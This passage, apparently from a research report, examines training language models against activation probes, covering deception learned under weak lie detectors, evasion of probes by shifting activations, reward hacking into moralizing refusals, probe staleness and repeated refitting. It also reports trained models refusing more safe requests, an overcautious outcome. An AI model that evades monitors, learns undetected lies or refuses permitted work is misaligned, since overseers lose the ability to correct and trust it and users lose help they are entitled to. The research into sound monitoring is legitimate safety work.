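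A penalty on changes to the weights, (ν/2) · ‖w − w₀‖², is simpler because it needs no reference scores. As ν grows, it comes closer to freezing the monitor. At moderate strengths, it controls scores crudely. If one activation is usually around 10 and another around 0.1, changing either one's weight by 0.5 incurs the same penalty, but shifts w · h by 5 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, make the general point that a change in a network's weights may be a poor proxy for the change in its outputs. They propose measuring and limiting the distance between outputs directly. For a linear probe, the average squared change in w · h is

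E[((w − w₀) · h)²] = (w − w₀)ᵀ E[hhᵀ] (w − w₀)

so this amounts to a weight penalty that counts each direction according to how strongly the activations vary along it, measured from zero.

Neither version can correct for a change in the activations. The quarter turn described earlier made the probe useless without changing its weights, so the weight penalty would have stayed at zero. A reference monitor that uses the same altered activations would also drift, so q is a reliable anchor only if it comes from an unchanged copy of the model or from another source.

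### The information in the score

Two penalties from research on concept bottlenecks limit what a score can carry. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a small network that predicts each concept's score from its true label alone. The main network's loss is lower when these predictions are accurate, so it has an incentive to drop everything else from the score. In the ideal case,

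I(Z; X | C) = 0

which means that once the label C is known, the input X reveals nothing more about the score Z.

The penalty would apply to the code in which 0.99 and 0.999 showed whether someone needed a file, but it would also apply to honest uncertainty. Monitor A gave some revoked deletions 0.9 and others 0.7 because the evidence was stronger in some conversations than in others. The ideal condition would not allow that difference. The penalty therefore suits a score that another trained component will use, but it could damage the calibration that a gate depends on.

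*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that concept scores carry about the input while preserving what they carry about the final answer. This is probably a weaker defence against leakage, because joint training tends to put extra information about the answer into the scores.

### A KL penalty on the model's outputs

The remaining way for a score to drift is through the model. In reinforcement learning, engineers often anchor the model by maximising

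E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

R(y) is the reward for an answer y, and the averages are over answers that the trained model writes. The penalty is large when the trained model often writes text that the original model would rarely have written. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the original file agent makes an undetected forbidden deletion in one attempt out of 10,000 and stops in all the others. As before, the undetected deletion earns 1 and stopping earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the best model makes the forbidden deletion in about 4% of attempts. With β = 0.05, it does so in about 94%. Because the reward is divided by β inside an exponential, a modest change in β can change which behaviour is more common.

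The penalty depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to text, so it doesn't prevent changes to the activations that leave those probabilities unchanged, such as the quarter turn.

### Cundy and Gleave's lie detector

Cundy and Gleave measured the effect of a KL penalty when a lie detector helps label the training data. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the background. They fitted a logistic detector to 5% of these pairs, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept another 5% for testing and used the rest for training.

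In the simulated labels, an undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, the labeller preferred a detected lie to the truth only about 5% of the time. Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's true positive rate by changing its threshold, then trained models with either DPO or GRPO. DPO used the fixed pairs. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those that a learned reward model scored above the group's average.

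Under GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive once the true positive rate fell below about 75%. An appendix gives a lower threshold, near 60%, for the standard reward model and one near 75% for a stronger reward model. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Llama-3.1-8B had already lied in 22% of its answers before this training, so DPO did not make it much more deceptive. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

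| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The GRPO threshold is surprisingly high. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying has a higher expected reward only when t is below 1/3. At t = 0.7, its expected reward is −0.1. The models nevertheless became deceptive at detection rates of 60% to 75%, which suggests that they were not lying indiscriminately. The true positive rate is an average over the lies in the dataset, and GRPO can reinforce the kinds that the detector catches least often. If the detector catches only 10% of some kind of lie, that kind earns 1.7 on average. Consistent with this, Cundy and Gleave found that the trained models' lies nearly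 always escaped the detector used in training. Whether lying earns more than honesty therefore depends on the detection rate for lies the model can learn to tell, which may be far below the rate on a test set.

DPO gives the model much less opportunity to find such lies, because the model never samples its own answers during training. It can learn that labellers sometimes prefer lies, but it can't easily learn which lies escape detection.

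Cundy and Gleave then varied β. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. They suggest that with the better detector, the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn to favour them. Consistent with this explanation, the stronger reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when it caught 88%. Under DPO, changing β had no significant effect.

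The KL penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest. A penalty for moving away from a deceptive reference model would tend to preserve its deception, much as a score anchor preserves the errors in q.

A higher detection rate also brings more false alarms. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiment, an expensive labeller rechecked every flagged answer, so false alarms cost only money. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave used the flags as labels without rechecking, which they calculate would avoid 48,600 expensive checks in a typical run. Deception was again mostly low at detection rates of 80–90%, but higher at rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. One model trained with a 95% detection rate was much more deceptive than the others.

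The pattern may not carry over to the largest models. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size, although all three became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Detectors improve slightly in larger models, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

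### Where a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Some models then earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model.

A KL penalty can fail because KL grows slowly with rarity. If the original model writes some text with probability ρ, and the trained model writes it with a larger but still small probability ε, this adds roughly ε · ln(ε/ρ) to the KL. Making the text a million times rarer in the original model adds only about 14ε. If the reward mistakenly given to the text grows faster than that, the reward exceeds the penalty by more as the text gets rarer. Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found that the errors appeared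 to be light-tailed, in which case a KL penalty can work.

A probe's score lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed, although an uncapped logit's errors might be. Bounding the score rules out only the most extreme failure. The rewards in Cundy and Gleave's labels were also bounded, but most of their models' answers were still lies when β was low and the detector missed a third of lies.

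A KL penalty can also keep the divergence it measures low without protecting the monitor. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to lower the scores of harmfulness probes, passing gradients through the probes. They added a penalty of β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), with β set to 4 or 16, and computed it only on ordinary, harmless exchanges. This reversed form of KL is large when the trained model, π, gives low probability to text that the original model, π₀, favours.

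When the probes' weights stayed fixed, the probe loss fell to zero because the activations moved across the probe's boundary, but the models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty protected ordinary abilities, and the models' results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to those of the original models.

Libon and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour by updating the probes throughout training. But the penalty did not cover the models' replies to harmful requests, so it did little to determine what they wrote. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of these requests. They often reinterpreted the request as harmless, and many replies, particularly from Mistral 7B, were incoherent. The same method made a third model, Qwen3-14B, more honest without this loss of coherence.

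### Improving a probe without changing the model

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a KL penalty for the opposite purpose. They wanted to change the model's activations so that a probe could detect invented names, dates and citations more easily, while leaving its answers alone. They trained the probe together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise fixed model, on the loss

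L = (1 − λ_reg) · L_probe + λ_reg · L_reg

L_probe measures how well the probe's scores match the labels. The experiments compared two choices for L_reg, the KL divergence from the original model and an ordinary language-modelling loss. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

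| Training | KL from original | Win rate | MMLU | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only, no adapter | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapter, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, language-modelling loss, λ_reg = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapter, KL penalty, λ_reg = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, KL penalty, λ_reg = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

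Without a penalty, the adapter improved detection but made the model noticeably worse. A KL weight of 0.5 kept about 90% of the improvement in AUROC and removed about 96% of the change in the model's outputs. The language-modelling loss was less reliable because raising its weight did not consistently bring the model closer to the original.

With little regularisation, some adapted models answered more cautiously. One still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it could not confirm the name. These are isolated examples from models with the probe on the last layer, but they show that training a monitor can alter a model's behaviour even when the loss does not reward the change.

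This is evidence for joint training under an anchor, but honesty was easy in this task because no term in the loss rewarded a wrong score. Δ was therefore effectively zero. The file agent's monitor would be trained alongside a main objective that rewards missed violations, and the KL penalty in Obeso and colleagues' loss would not counter that pressure on the probe's own weights.

### Penalizing only underestimated risk

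A missed violation is often worse than a false alarm, so engineers may want to penalize only scores that are too low. One way is to add μ · max(0, q − g), where q is again a trusted estimate of the risk. When the score is below q, it settles where

g − p = ((Δ + μ)/λ) · g(1 − g)

The penalty counteracts a negative pull on the score. For the deletion with p = q = 0.9, λ = 1 and Δ = −5, a weight of 4 leaves a pull of −1 and a score of 0.68, and a weight of 5 or more restores the score to 0.9. The penalty is zero when the score is above q, so it doesn't stop a positive pull from inflating scores. It can also cause false alarms if q is too high. For example, with a true probability of 0.3, a reference of 0.9 and a weight of 10, the score rises to 0.87.

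Reinforcement learning for robots offers a related method that needs no trusted reference. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to estimate Q(s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s will lead to a catastrophic failure such as a fall. The critic minimises

−α · (E_policy[Q] − E_record[Q]) + ½ · E_record[(Q − target)²]

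The last term fits the critic to recorded experience, with a target based on whether a failure occurred and on the critic's estimate for what came next. The first term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy chooses and lowers it for actions in the record. If each estimate can vary independently, the minimum is at

Q = target + α · (π(a|s)/D(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is how often the policy chooses the action and D(a|s) is how often it appears in the record for that state. With α = 0.05, an action that the policy chooses 60% of the time but that makes up only 20% of the record gets an extra 0.10 of estimated risk. The method thus adds caution where the policy has moved beyond its data, which is where a negative task pull would otherwise do most damage to a monitor. It does not raise every estimate, since actions that the policy has largely abandoned get lower ones.

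The critic also works as a gate. If an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the robot draws another action from its policy, up to 100 times, and if none passes it takes the one with the lowest estimate. A KL limit δ keeps each new policy close to the last. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy's expected failure rate is at most

χ + ζ − m/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

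Here χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ is sampling error, m is the critic's average overestimate, γ is the discount on future events, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. More overestimation tightens the bound, and larger policy updates loosen it. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the last term is multiplied by almost 10,000, so the guarantee is weak unless the updates are tiny.

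In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches, with similar or better task performance. Quite a few failures still occurred early in training, even with the permitted rate set to zero, because the critic had not yet learned to recognise danger. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

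Caution does not make up for a poorly trained safety component. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a critic determines when a robot switches from its task policy to a safety policy. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. On a pole-balancing task, every mistake followed a switch that came too late. Just before a typical failure, the estimates from the ensemble of critics differed sharply, a sign that the critics had been trained on too few similar situations.

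These robots also have an advantage over the file agent, because the simulator reports every fall.

### The cost of a strong anchor

An anchor limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose the original file agent asks the user before an ambiguous deletion in only one attempt out of 10,000, and that asking earns 0.6 more than its usual behaviour. By the same KL arithmetic as for the undetected deletion, the best model with β = 0.1 asks in only about 4% of attempts. Lowering β to 0.05 would allow more asking, but also more undetected deletions. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β, and they doubt that a penalty as strong as their own would be practical at that scale.

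The same trade-off affects the other anchors. A strong weight penalty keeps a monitor from learning about new ways users withdraw permission, and a strong reference penalty keeps it from correcting the reference's mistakes. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments, stricter limits on failure slowed learning of the task.

An anchor also cannot supply information that is missing from both the labels and the reference. If the labels cover only a flat "stop", a reference monitor fitted to them may score a change of plan at 0.1, and a large μ would then keep the new monitor's score near 0.1.

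More labels of the same quality don't fix errors in the labelling process either. Obeso and colleagues had Claude check each name and date with a web search, and tested the procedure on 100 passages in which they had inserted errors. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A probe that reproduced such labels perfectly would still miss about one error in five, whatever the value of λ_reg.

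## Freezing the monitor, freezing a copy of the model, or refitting

Besides adding an anchor, engineers choose which model's activations the probe uses and whether the probe's weights change during training. They can keep the probe fixed and apply it either to the live model, meaning the model in training, or to a frozen copy of the original model that processes the live model's text. Alternatively, they can keep refitting the probe to the live model's activations.

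In the table, h₀(x) stands for the original model's activations on a text x and hₜ(x) for the live model's activations after t training steps. The original probe is p₀, and pₜ is a probe refitted at step t.

| Arrangement | Score | What can still drift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on the live model | p₀(hₜ(x)) | The text and the model's encoding of it |
| Frozen probe on a frozen copy | p₀(h₀(x)) | The text |
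| Refitted probe on the live model | pₜ(hₜ(x)) | The text, the encoding and the probe |

Wong and colleagues measured representation drift as the live model's score minus the frozen copy's score for the same text. Suppose training rotates the file agent's activations by the quarter turn described earlier. A frozen probe on the live agent then scores every deletion at 0.5. The frozen copy's score stays the same because its weights haven't changed. Refitting the probe recovers the new direction, as long as the labelled conversations still resemble what the agent does.

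The live model writes the text in all three arrangements, so it can always learn to write things that the probe misjudges.

### Features as rewards, step by step

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, using a frozen copy of the model. They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. Prasad and colleagues then fitted two probes to predict those labels. A localization probe finds the words that make up a claim, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.

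When the classification probe flags a claim, the model receives a separate prompt, chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and then writes a response. A good retraction identifies the specific mistake, and a good correction also replaces it with something true. Because these are different skills, Prasad and colleagues fitted a separate reward probe for each, again using Gemini's labels.

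The reward probes run on the frozen copy, so only the wording of a response affects their scores. The reward is the product of the probe's score and two ratings that the original model gives in writing, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. A response that gets a high probe score but makes no sense therefore gets a low reward. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the reward includes an adjustment meant to keep the mix near 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Training ran for 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

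The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At test time it wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. The 58 points break down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the text after them more accurate | 35 |
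| Responses resolve the flagged errors | 13 |

Only part of this came from training on the probes' scores. In a shorter account of the work, Prasad and colleagues report that the original model, with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the answer, already achieved 24.9 points of the in-context kind. The clearest effects of training are therefore the 10 points from the model itself and its better responses to flagged claims.

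The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its 10-point gain did not come from making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If the probes had learned one of Gemini's mistakes and the model had exploited it, the evaluation could have counted that as a success. Manual audits of the labels reduce this risk.

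### How well the probes worked on the trained model

In use, the localization and classification probes run on the trained model's own activations. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were hallucinated (precision), and they caught 56% of all hallucinations (recall). Of the hallucinations they caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

The low recall may have causes other than drift. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, using the original model's activations and claims that Gemini had marked out. In use, both the activations and the method of marking out claims were different, and nobody had tuned the threshold for the new conditions. To separate these causes, we would need the recall with the original model under the same conditions, which Prasad and colleagues don't report.

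The reward probes were tested for drift by using them to choose the best of 32 responses, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained model. The share of errors resolved was about the same. Developers who only need to rank responses could therefore discard the frozen copy of the model after training.

This is weaker evidence for a gate, because choosing the best of 32 depends only on the order of the scores, which can stay the same under a shift that makes a fixed threshold useless. The comparison also comes from a single training run.

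The experiment can't establish the shorter account's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The reward came from the frozen copy, so a change in the live model's representations could not have raised it. The transfer test does suggest that the representations changed little as a side effect of training. The model's real alternative to better behaviour was to find wording that fooled the probe. Prasad and colleagues think learning the behaviour was easier in this case, but add that this could plausibly change with further optimisation.

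### Longer training against a frozen copy

In a later Goodfire study that further examined the use of a frozen copy, Fel and colleagues trained two models to stop helping with harmful requests, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. They compared a loss that passes gradients through a probe against rewards based on a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, with harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

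| Source of the score | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Refitted probe on live model, with gradients | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Refitted direction on live model, as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Fixed direction on frozen copy, as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The two rewards gave nearly identical results, so in this experiment the frozen copy added little protection for the original probe beyond that from removing the gradient. That may not hold elsewhere, since Wong and colleagues found drift in a live model without any gradient through the probe. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once.

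Both rewards also made the model refuse more often. On safe requests not used to choose the final model, the share it answered fell from 91% to 67% with the frozen copy and to 72% with the live direction.

With longer training against the frozen copy, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The direction correctly scored these as harmless, but the reward measured only harmlessness, so the model could earn a high reward with these extreme answers. The hallucination experiment also rated answers for legibility and staying on topic, which would probably have penalized some of them.

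### What the text doesn't reveal

A frozen copy can detect only properties that can be inferred from the text. It is well suited to detecting whether the user has revoked permission, because the "stop" message is in the conversation and the copy can process it as well as the live model can. It is less suited to detecting why the live model deleted a file. If training has taught the live model to delete files to look productive, and it writes the same command that an honest model would, the copy's activations are identical in both cases.

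The live model's activations might contain that motive, but probes may be poor at finding it. A 2026 conference paper, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes meant to detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

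A further test used models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe's AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 when the textual clues were present. The bias probe's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

If much of a probe's accuracy comes from the text, engineers lose less than they might expect by moving the probe to a frozen copy of the model. But a high AUROC on ordinary test conversations is then poor evidence that the probe would detect violations that leave no trace in the text, which are the ones that reinforcement learning against the copy rewards.

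### Frozen probes go stale

A frozen probe can also fail because its inputs change, even if nobody trains against it. Kramár and colleagues measured this while developing Google's probes for cyberattack requests. The table shows the share of attacks that three of their probes missed in short prompts and in very long prompts that surrounded the request with whole code repositories.

| Probe | Trained on | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
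|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | Short prompts | 14% | 99% |
| Attention | Short prompts | 10% | 88% |
| Attention | Short and long prompts | 9% | 1% |

When a monitor averages over a very long prompt, a short harmful passage hardly affects the score. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. A new design that uses the highest score from any short window of text missed only 3% of long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

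The underlying model stayed the same in these tests, so a frozen copy would have the same problem if, for example, training made the file agent's transcripts much longer than the ones its probe was fitted on.

Ordinary updates to a model can make a probe stale too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in up to twelve ways. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

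The damage varied widely between properties. Across all updates, 57% of the private-information probes had a large drop, but only 8% of the refusal probes did, even though some updates retrained refusal. Engineers therefore can't assume that the probe at risk is the one for the behaviour they are changing.

None of this training targeted the probes, so the file agent's monitor is likely to become somewhat stale too. Fel and colleagues saw this staleness in a puzzle task where a model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and on honest actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training passed gradients through the probe. It fell to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other runs, including those where a separate fixed model supplied the score.

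### Repairing a probe without new labels

The property usually survives an ordinary update, and only its encoding changes. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. Engineers run the same prompts through the original and updated models and fit a map A that turns the new activations back into the old ones. The old probe then gives the score

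p₀(A · hₜ(x))

Realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in the test. If the map A were perfect, A · hₜ(x) would equal h₀(x), and the score would match a frozen copy's. Realignment therefore approximates that score without keeping a second model running all the time, although engineers need the original model each time they fit the map.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result for models still in training. A map fitted to pairs of activations restored the probe in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probe had lost, so real drift is more complicated than the quarter turn in the file-agent example. The paper concludes that monitoring a model during training requires an explicit procedure for recalibrating the probe.

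Another option is a probe that depends less on the model's internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a set of anchor examples. If the engineers also run the anchors through the updated model, a rotation Q affects both sides equally and cancels out:

(Qh) · (Qa) = h · a

Here *a* is an anchor's activation. Standard probes performed worse after the researchers fine-tuned models on refusals, but on Qwen2.5-7B, probes using a global set of anchors lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

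These repairs address changes that disrupt a probe as a side effect. The three studies tested quantization, fine-tuning and continued training, and none rewarded the model for a low probe score. A model trained with that reward might change its encoding in ways that a simple map can't undo.

### The dispute over refitting during training

Refitting a probe throughout training keeps its score informative, which also makes it a more effective training signal. That is why refitted probes reduced harmfulness in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* but fixed probes did not. The refitted probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees over 50 training steps as the model's encoding changed.

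In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda considers retraining the probe during training more worrying than keeping it fixed. Nanda argues that a model trained against a fixed probe can probably still be monitored with a new one. But if developers retrain the probe every 100 steps, training also pushes the model away from each new encoding that a probe can detect. This might eventually produce a model whose internal states are hard to probe at all.

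The argument depends on how the model can lower the score. Against a fixed probe, it can shift its activations in one direction, after which the penalty is small and the pressure mostly stops. Refitting the probe makes that shift stop working, so the model can lower the score permanently only by changing its behaviour or by encoding the property so that no probe of that kind can find it.

A commenter on the essay replied that the conclusion doesn't follow from seeing a model shift its encoding once. The commenter distinguished three outcomes:

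- x: the model changes its behaviour and keeps its encoding.
- y: the model changes its encoding, but a refitted probe still works.
- z: the model changes its encoding, and refitting no longer helps.

Observing y is a reason to expect more shifts, but they could all be of the same readable kind, so y alone is not evidence that z has become more likely. Nanda answered that the concern was repetition, because continued refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

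The two positions are compatible. Suppose that each refit carries a 1% chance that the next shift will be unreadable, whatever happened before. One refit is a small risk, as the commenter says, but the chance of at least one unreadable shift is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, after 50 refits and more than 99% after 500. If the model changes its behaviour early, the pressure falls and so does the risk from later refits. The remaining disagreement is about how large the chance per refit is and how quickly it shrinks.

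### Evidence from repeated refitting

Experiments on language models have so far supported the commenter's view. After the 50 steps of training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. The best layer stayed readable even when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every training step, although some later layers became harder to read.

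Fel and colleagues extended this kind of training to 400 updates on Mistral. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it scored harmful answers lower than safe ones more often than not. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. The activations also grew much larger and passed a size limit beyond which the training code ignored them. The model could therefore avoid part of the penalty without making harmful answers harder for a new probe to detect.

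Both studies tested the new probes on answers the trained models had not written. The results show that these models still encode harmfulness in text they are given, but are weaker evidence about violations a trained model might commit itself, especially since the models produced few clearly harmful answers to test after training.

The best evidence for Nanda's worry comes from an image model, DINOv2. Fel and colleagues trained it to tell land birds from water birds on pictures where the background always matched the bird. They wanted the model to ignore the background, so they penalized its use of the direction in its activations that distinguished land from water.

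With that direction fixed, the model moved the background information to another direction and kept using it. Recomputing the direction often enough during training prevented this. When it was recomputed every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%, but with longer gaps the information could return between updates.

The result depended on the penalty. One version penalized only how strongly the model's answer responded to the background direction, and the model stopped relying on the background while it stayed readable. Another version multiplied this response by the size of the background signal, so the model could also lower the penalty by shrinking that signal to zero. The activations for land and water scenes then merged, and even a newly fitted nonlinear probe could not separate them.

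Fel and colleagues also tested methods that remove a concept directly from one layer. After they applied one such method, LEACE, a refitted linear probe's AUROC at that layer fell to 0.59, while a nonlinear probe's stayed above 0.98. Information about the background had moved into how activations varied together, and later layers made it detectable by linear probes again. A refitted linear probe can therefore miss an encoding that a nonlinear probe, or a linear probe two layers later, can still detect.

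The bird task may make erasure unusually easy, because the model doesn't need the background to identify the bird. But a language model has to recognise harmful requests to treat them differently, and the file agent has to represent whether permission still stands in order to respect it. Erasing that information would probably hurt the desired behaviour. Refitting seems more dangerous for properties that the main task doesn't need, such as whether the agent thinks someone is watching.

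The experiments also suggest that refitting does the most harm when combined with gradients. In the Mistral results, the original probe's AUROC was 0.84 after training with a direction that was refitted after every update and used only as a reward. It fell to 0.64 when a refitted probe was used with gradients.

### Compute, memory and labels

A frozen probe on the live model adds almost no computation or memory to training. A frozen copy requires a second pass over each answer and enough memory for a second model, about 24 gigabytes for 12 billion parameters at two bytes each. Many developers already have such a copy in memory because a KL penalty needs the original model's probabilities. If they train only a LoRA adapter, they can recover the original model by switching the adapter off.

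Even with the extra pass, the probes remained much cheaper than an external grader by Prasad and colleagues' estimate, but the exact costs are less certain. In their shorter account, they give the cost of the training run as roughly $2,500, which is less than the paper's estimate for the rewards alone.

Refitting takes more computation. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the single linear probe got 2,000 small updates after each change to the model, or 100,000 over the run. The probe was fitted to 1,500 labelled answers, so recomputing all of their activations after each change would take 75,000 passes through the model, which wrote only 800 answers of its own during training. Processing an existing answer is much faster than writing one, but the overhead is still considerable.

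People disagree about how hard this would be at a large AI company. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda calls fitting such methods into highly optimised training systems a "massive pain" and expects companies to do it only for a large benefit. When a commenter asked why developers couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward, Nanda agreed that this would be only fairly annoying, but expected retraining a probe mid-run to be very annoying. In reply, a commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most and said regular refitting wouldn't be that bad either.

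These figures don't include new labelling, because the harmfulness experiments reused the same 1,500 answers throughout. Refitting on the same answers lets the probe follow changes in the model's encoding, but gives it no examples of new kinds of violation. To supply those for the file agent, someone would have to keep reading its latest deletions. If each of 50 refits used 200 newly labelled conversations, at two minutes per conversation, the labelling would take more than 330 hours.

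## Tests of whether the monitor still measures what it is named for

A few hundred labeled cases are enough to check whether the file agent's monitor still works, far fewer than refitting it repeatedly would require. No single test covers every way a monitor can fail, so the table lists seven tests in a sensible order to run them.

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it misses | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
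| Fresh labels | Missed violations in the system's current behaviour | Violations that labellers can't recognise or that are too rare to appear in the sample | Published |
| Recalibration | Scores that have shifted but kept their order | Poor ranking within a small group of cases | Published |
| Refitted probe | An old probe that no longer fits the model's encoding | A new probe that relies on a different cue | Published |
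| Same text, two models | A change in the model's encoding | New wording that the probe misjudges on both models | Published |
| Shuffled labels | A probe that does well by memorising or by luck | A real but irrelevant cue | Published |
| Forced gate | A gate that the system ignores or works around | A wrong score | Adapted from concept models |
| New partner | A private code between the monitor and the gated component | A wrong score that any partner would use in the same way | New proposal, untested |

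### Fresh labels and recalibration

To get fresh labels, engineers collect actions that the trained system proposes and have someone label them without seeing the monitor's scores. For the file agent, they have to record each proposed deletion before the gate acts on it and include the deletions the gate allows.

A monitor can score much better on old test data than on what the model produces as it trains. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies, a task where it could earn extra reward by inventing facts. Their probe caught 68% of hallucinations in the data used to fit it, but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

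The sample should concentrate on things the system would do. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor it tested was weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer, because both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, looked acceptable on a standard benchmark but let through 19 in 20 of these requests. Combining several monitors didn't help, since they missed the same kind of request.

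Detecting rare violations takes large samples. If engineers read 300 randomly chosen deletions that the monitor allowed and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 such deletions a week would commit about 100 violations a week.

Recalibration uses the same labels. Engineers use half of them to choose a new threshold that restores the desired false positive rate, then measure the true positive rate on the other half. If the monitor catches as many violations as it used to, its scores have only shifted.

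Across the model updates that Duan tested, harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the losses were 0.014 in AUROC and 12 percentage points.

### Refitting the probe and comparing two models

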